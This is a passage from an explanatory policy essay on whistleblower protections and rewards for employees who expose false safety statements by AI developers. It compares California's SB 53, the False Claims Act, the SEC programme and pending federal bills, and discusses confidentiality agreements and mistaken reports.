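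Suppose twelve people know about the crash and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). Raising each person's chance to 10% increases that to 72%. In the earlier example where the developer's gain and loss were both $100 million, lying stopped being profitable once the chance of discovery passed 50%. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and each may wait for someone else to report it.

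Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said that they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

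### Protection and rewards

| | Who can use it | Reward | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | None | Violations of the act, and serious dangers from catastrophic risk |
| False Claims Act | Private persons, including employees | 15–30% of what the government recovers | False claims involving federal money |
| SEC programme | Anyone with original information | 10–30% of penalties, if they exceed $1 million | Violations of securities law, including lies to investors |

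California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish covered employees for reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, a list that does not include journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove it had legitimate, independent reasons, and Mondaq notes that a court can award her legal fees. But many engineers who might notice a false statement don't work on safety incidents, so the act's special protections don't cover them.

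Protection can at best put the employee back where she was, while a reward can make up for the risk she took. She could receive $4.5 million to $9 million of the $30 million that the developer owed in the False Claims Act example. The SEC has paid as much as $279 million to one whistleblower. Its programme can also apply to private AI developers, because they sell shares to investors. However, the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the 2010 law that created the programme does not protect an employee who reports only to her manager.

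Adding these rewards to SB 53 would achieve little without larger fines. A 20% share of the law's maximum $1 million penalty is $200,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

Rewards seem to bring out more reports. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward because the government pays many of the bills. In other industries they exposed 14%. Health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly covered by the SEC's whistleblower rewards with companies already covered by similar state laws, and estimated that the SEC's rewards reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. Neither study concerned AI, where an employee may find it much harder to distinguish a lie from a disagreement over a test.

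### Confidentiality agreements

Departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. After the news site Vox reported this in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the agreements. Whistleblowers later asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged reports to regulators.

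Signed statements can hide misconduct as well as expose it. SEC rules forbid using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities law violations to the agency. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that required staff to keep information secret, with no exception for whistleblowers. Some departing employees also had to state that they had not complained to any government agency.

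Federal law also protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This could cover an engineer who gives a prosecutor the log of a skipped test. It less clearly covers an engineer who reports a dangerous model whose release broke no rule. SB 53 fills part of that gap by protecting reports of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even when the developer has not violated the act.

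### Mistaken reports

An employee can honestly report a false statement and be wrong, because an engineer who saw the twelfth test crash may not know that a colleague reran it successfully the next morning. Suppose ten of 200 attestations are false and employees report seven of them, but 5% of the 190 true ones are also reported. The regulator would then receive seven correct reports and nine or ten mistaken ones.

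Mistaken reports would be tolerable if the regulator could quickly rule out most of them. With a signed and time-stamped log, the regulator could confirm within minutes that the test had finished, and the officer would not spend months under suspicion. Protection should depend on whether the employee had reasonable grounds, not on whether she turned out to be right. SB 53 takes this approach by requiring "reasonable cause".

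Rewards may encourage weak cases or tempt people to wait while the damages grow. The False Claims Act and the SEC programme discourage baseless reports by paying only when the government recovers money. To encourage employees to tell the company first, the SEC dates their report from the day they told the company if they contact the agency within 120 days.

### Federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report violations of law or serious dangers from AI. The bill offers no reward for reporting, but someone who lost her job for doing so could get it back with double the lost pay, and an employment contract could not waive her rights.

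The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, also from 2025, would pay people who report export control violations 10% to 30% of the fines collected. In the earlier example of a $60 million sale with a maximum fine of $120 million, a warehouse worker who exposed the diversion could receive up to $36 million. Both bills have the same January deadline, and neither would pay an engineer for exposing a false safety report.
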